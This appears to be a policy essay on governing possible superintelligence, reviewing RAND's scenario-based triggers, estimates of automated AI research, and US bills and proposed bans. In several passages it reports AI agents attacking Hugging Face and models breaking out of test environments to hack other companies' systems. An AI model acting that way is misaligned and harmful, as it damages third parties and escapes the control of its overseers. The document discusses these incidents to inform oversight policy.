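In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues at RAND offered a way to plan without choosing a date. Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did the primary drafting of their study, and the researchers directed, reviewed, fact-checked and revised it.

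Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because a war is plausible and would matter a great deal. Sarma and colleagues think planners should prepare for early AGI in the same way. They accept that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early, since a government that prepares too early still has useful experts and testing laboratories, while one that prepares too late may face dangerous systems without safeguards. But they also take the drawbacks of precaution seriously, so they prioritize investments that are valuable in every scenario.

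Their timing depends on the kind of policy:

- Security measures should respond to what AI has been shown to do, even before anyone sells it, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- Help for displaced workers can wait for visible effects on jobs, although governments have to set up the programmes in advance.
- Support for AI research and infrastructure should continue whatever people believe about timelines.

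The last recommendation, public money for frontier research, is less neutral than it looks. If a route to superintelligence exists, this funding makes reaching it more likely, so someone worried about superintelligence has a reason to be selective about which research to support. The other two recommendations are sensible, and they match each policy to evidence that governments can get.

### Have the triggers gone off?

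Sarma and colleagues also want governments to set concrete triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or AI substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind the longer timelines.

Nobody has clearly shown that AI has met the first condition. The longest reported time horizon is about one working week, and at METR's recent doubling time it would reach two weeks in less than four months. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis was far more than a person could write in several weeks, but Claude had human guidance, and a proof is not an ordinary software project. At OpenAI, agents working without human help still failed more than half of the research tasks that lasted two to four hours.

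Anthropic may already have met the second trigger, depending on what "substantially automated" means. If AI takes over a share $s$ of researchers' work and people do the rest at their old pace, the researchers finish $1/(1-s)$ times as fast. Automating half the work, for example, would make them twice as fast. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's doubled pace requires a labour speedup of 4 to 9 times, which on that assumption would mean AI had taken over 75 to 89 percent of the work. But if AI helps with every task and takes over none, the same speedup involves no full automation. The larger figures also fit poorly with METR's understanding that the most important parts of training still depend on people.

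A government that had adopted these triggers in April would now be arguing about definitions. Better triggers would specify the set of tasks, the success rate and the organisation that measures it. One could be, for example, an 80 percent success rate on a fixed set of two-week projects taken from companies' ordinary work. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would help with the second trigger. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to track how far AI systems develop later AI models on their own.

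Other indicators in the RAND study have moved more clearly. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that AI models had limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in areas such as cybersecurity. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The researchers also wrote that leading models were well below experts on research-level mathematics, but that was before the proofs that autumn. By their advice, the change in models' ability to operate on their own is a reason to strengthen security measures now.

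They are wary of tying indicators to automatic responses, because AI has already passed many remarkable milestones without any dramatic change in policy. Their caution is realistic, but a trigger that only requires officials to hold a meeting may not change much.

### What the main policies assume

Proposals for governing AI differ in how much they require people to believe about superintelligence. This table compares the main ones, from the least demanding to the most:

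| Policy | What it assumes | Main cost if superintelligence never comes |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience | Harms will come slowly enough for people to learn from them | Low, since most measures help anyway |
| FRONTIER Act | Danger comes mainly from very large training runs | Audits and reports |
| MONITOR Act | Testers can recognise a dangerous model before its release | Later releases |
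| SAFE AI Act | Very fast or fully automated AI research may need limits | Slower research, if the regulator imposes limits |
| Future of Life Institute's prohibition | Superintelligence may be possible, and nobody can yet build it safely | Depends on how governments enforce it |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence may be possible, and nobody should ever build it | A pause in advanced AI, and continuing controls |

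Narayanan and Kapoor want to make society more resilient, meaning better at absorbing harm and recovering from it. They prefer measures such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against hacking. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands, because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Almost none of this depends on whether superintelligence is feasible, so an agnostic can support most of it now.

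Resilience depends on how fast AI improves. Nielsen describes a broader strategy of this kind, in which people mostly allow innovation and deal with problems as they appear. He says it has worked for thousands of technologies, and he expects it to work for AI in the short term. But it assumes that AI will improve slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Technology sometimes advances suddenly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", had told President Truman that the bomb would never go off.

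Nielsen's main worry also doesn't depend on AI escaping human control. He thinks that superintelligence could help people find cheap ways to kill enormous numbers of others, such as an engineered virus, and that safeguards in one company's model won't help once others build models without them. Some resilience measures would reduce that danger at little cost. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, would also help against an ordinary terrorist.

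On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three bills before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have had to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. A compute threshold makes sense if superintelligence comes from scaling, but the law could miss superintelligence that comes from a new method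 needing much less computing power.

MONITOR would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That would not cover dangerous models that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI did with the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

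Nobody has to believe in superintelligence to support these parts of the bills. When Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors of SAFE AI, announced an outline of it in November, she pointed to something models have already done, which is to "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

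SAFE AI goes further in one respect. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Such limits could cost a great deal, and the case for them depends much more on whether recursive self-improvement is likely. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, although emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow 32-fold in that time. The delay therefore relies on progress being slow, even though the bill is mostly about the dangers of fast progress.

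On 22 October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). This is a lower bar than greatly exceeding the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

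The institute also published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe. Its president, Max Tegmark, said 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because the figure seems to count everyone except the 5 percent who supported the current lack of regulation, and someone can want regulation without objecting to the race.

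A ban on superintelligence would have to restrict the work that might lead to it, because governments can't wait until one exists to enforce the rule. That work also produces useful things, so restricting it would have a downside even if superintelligence is impossible.

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe in detail what this could involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the July version of FRONTIER. This would rule out training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.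 The coalition would also restrict research on better algorithms. People could go on using existing AI, but the halt might last for decades.

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would forgo useful AI, give up America's lead, hurt industry and open some paths to authoritarian control. They argue that it is still worthwhile because a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. That argument isn't enough for an agnostic, who also has to ask how much would be lost under the agreement and how much of the danger it would remove. Suppose it prevented 60 percent of a loss of 100. If its drawbacks amounted to a loss of 5, it would be worthwhile when the chance of the larger loss was above about 8 percent. If they amounted to 20, the threshold would be about 33 percent. Both thresholds lie within the agnostic's range, so she can neither dismiss nor endorse the agreement on these numbers.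 A pause by one country would do much less. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would go further than the Future of Life Institute and ban superintelligence permanently. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that their bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules. Some violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. Part of the bill's definition of superintelligence covers any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". A court would have to decide whether that includes a machine that proves theorems no mathematician can prove but can't learn an office job. A permanent ban is also hard to defend from an agnostic position, because it would stay in force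 even if researchers later found a safe way to build superintelligence.

Congress could now give a regulator the authority to limit AI research and specify the evidence that would justify using it. For an agnostic, this is better than either imposing a ban today or having no power to impose one. Holding the power in reserve does much less harm than using it, though a future government could abuse it. SAFE AI contains something like this authority, but Congress would need to shorten the 18-month wait and add triggers that are harder to dispute than RAND's to make it suit an agnostic.
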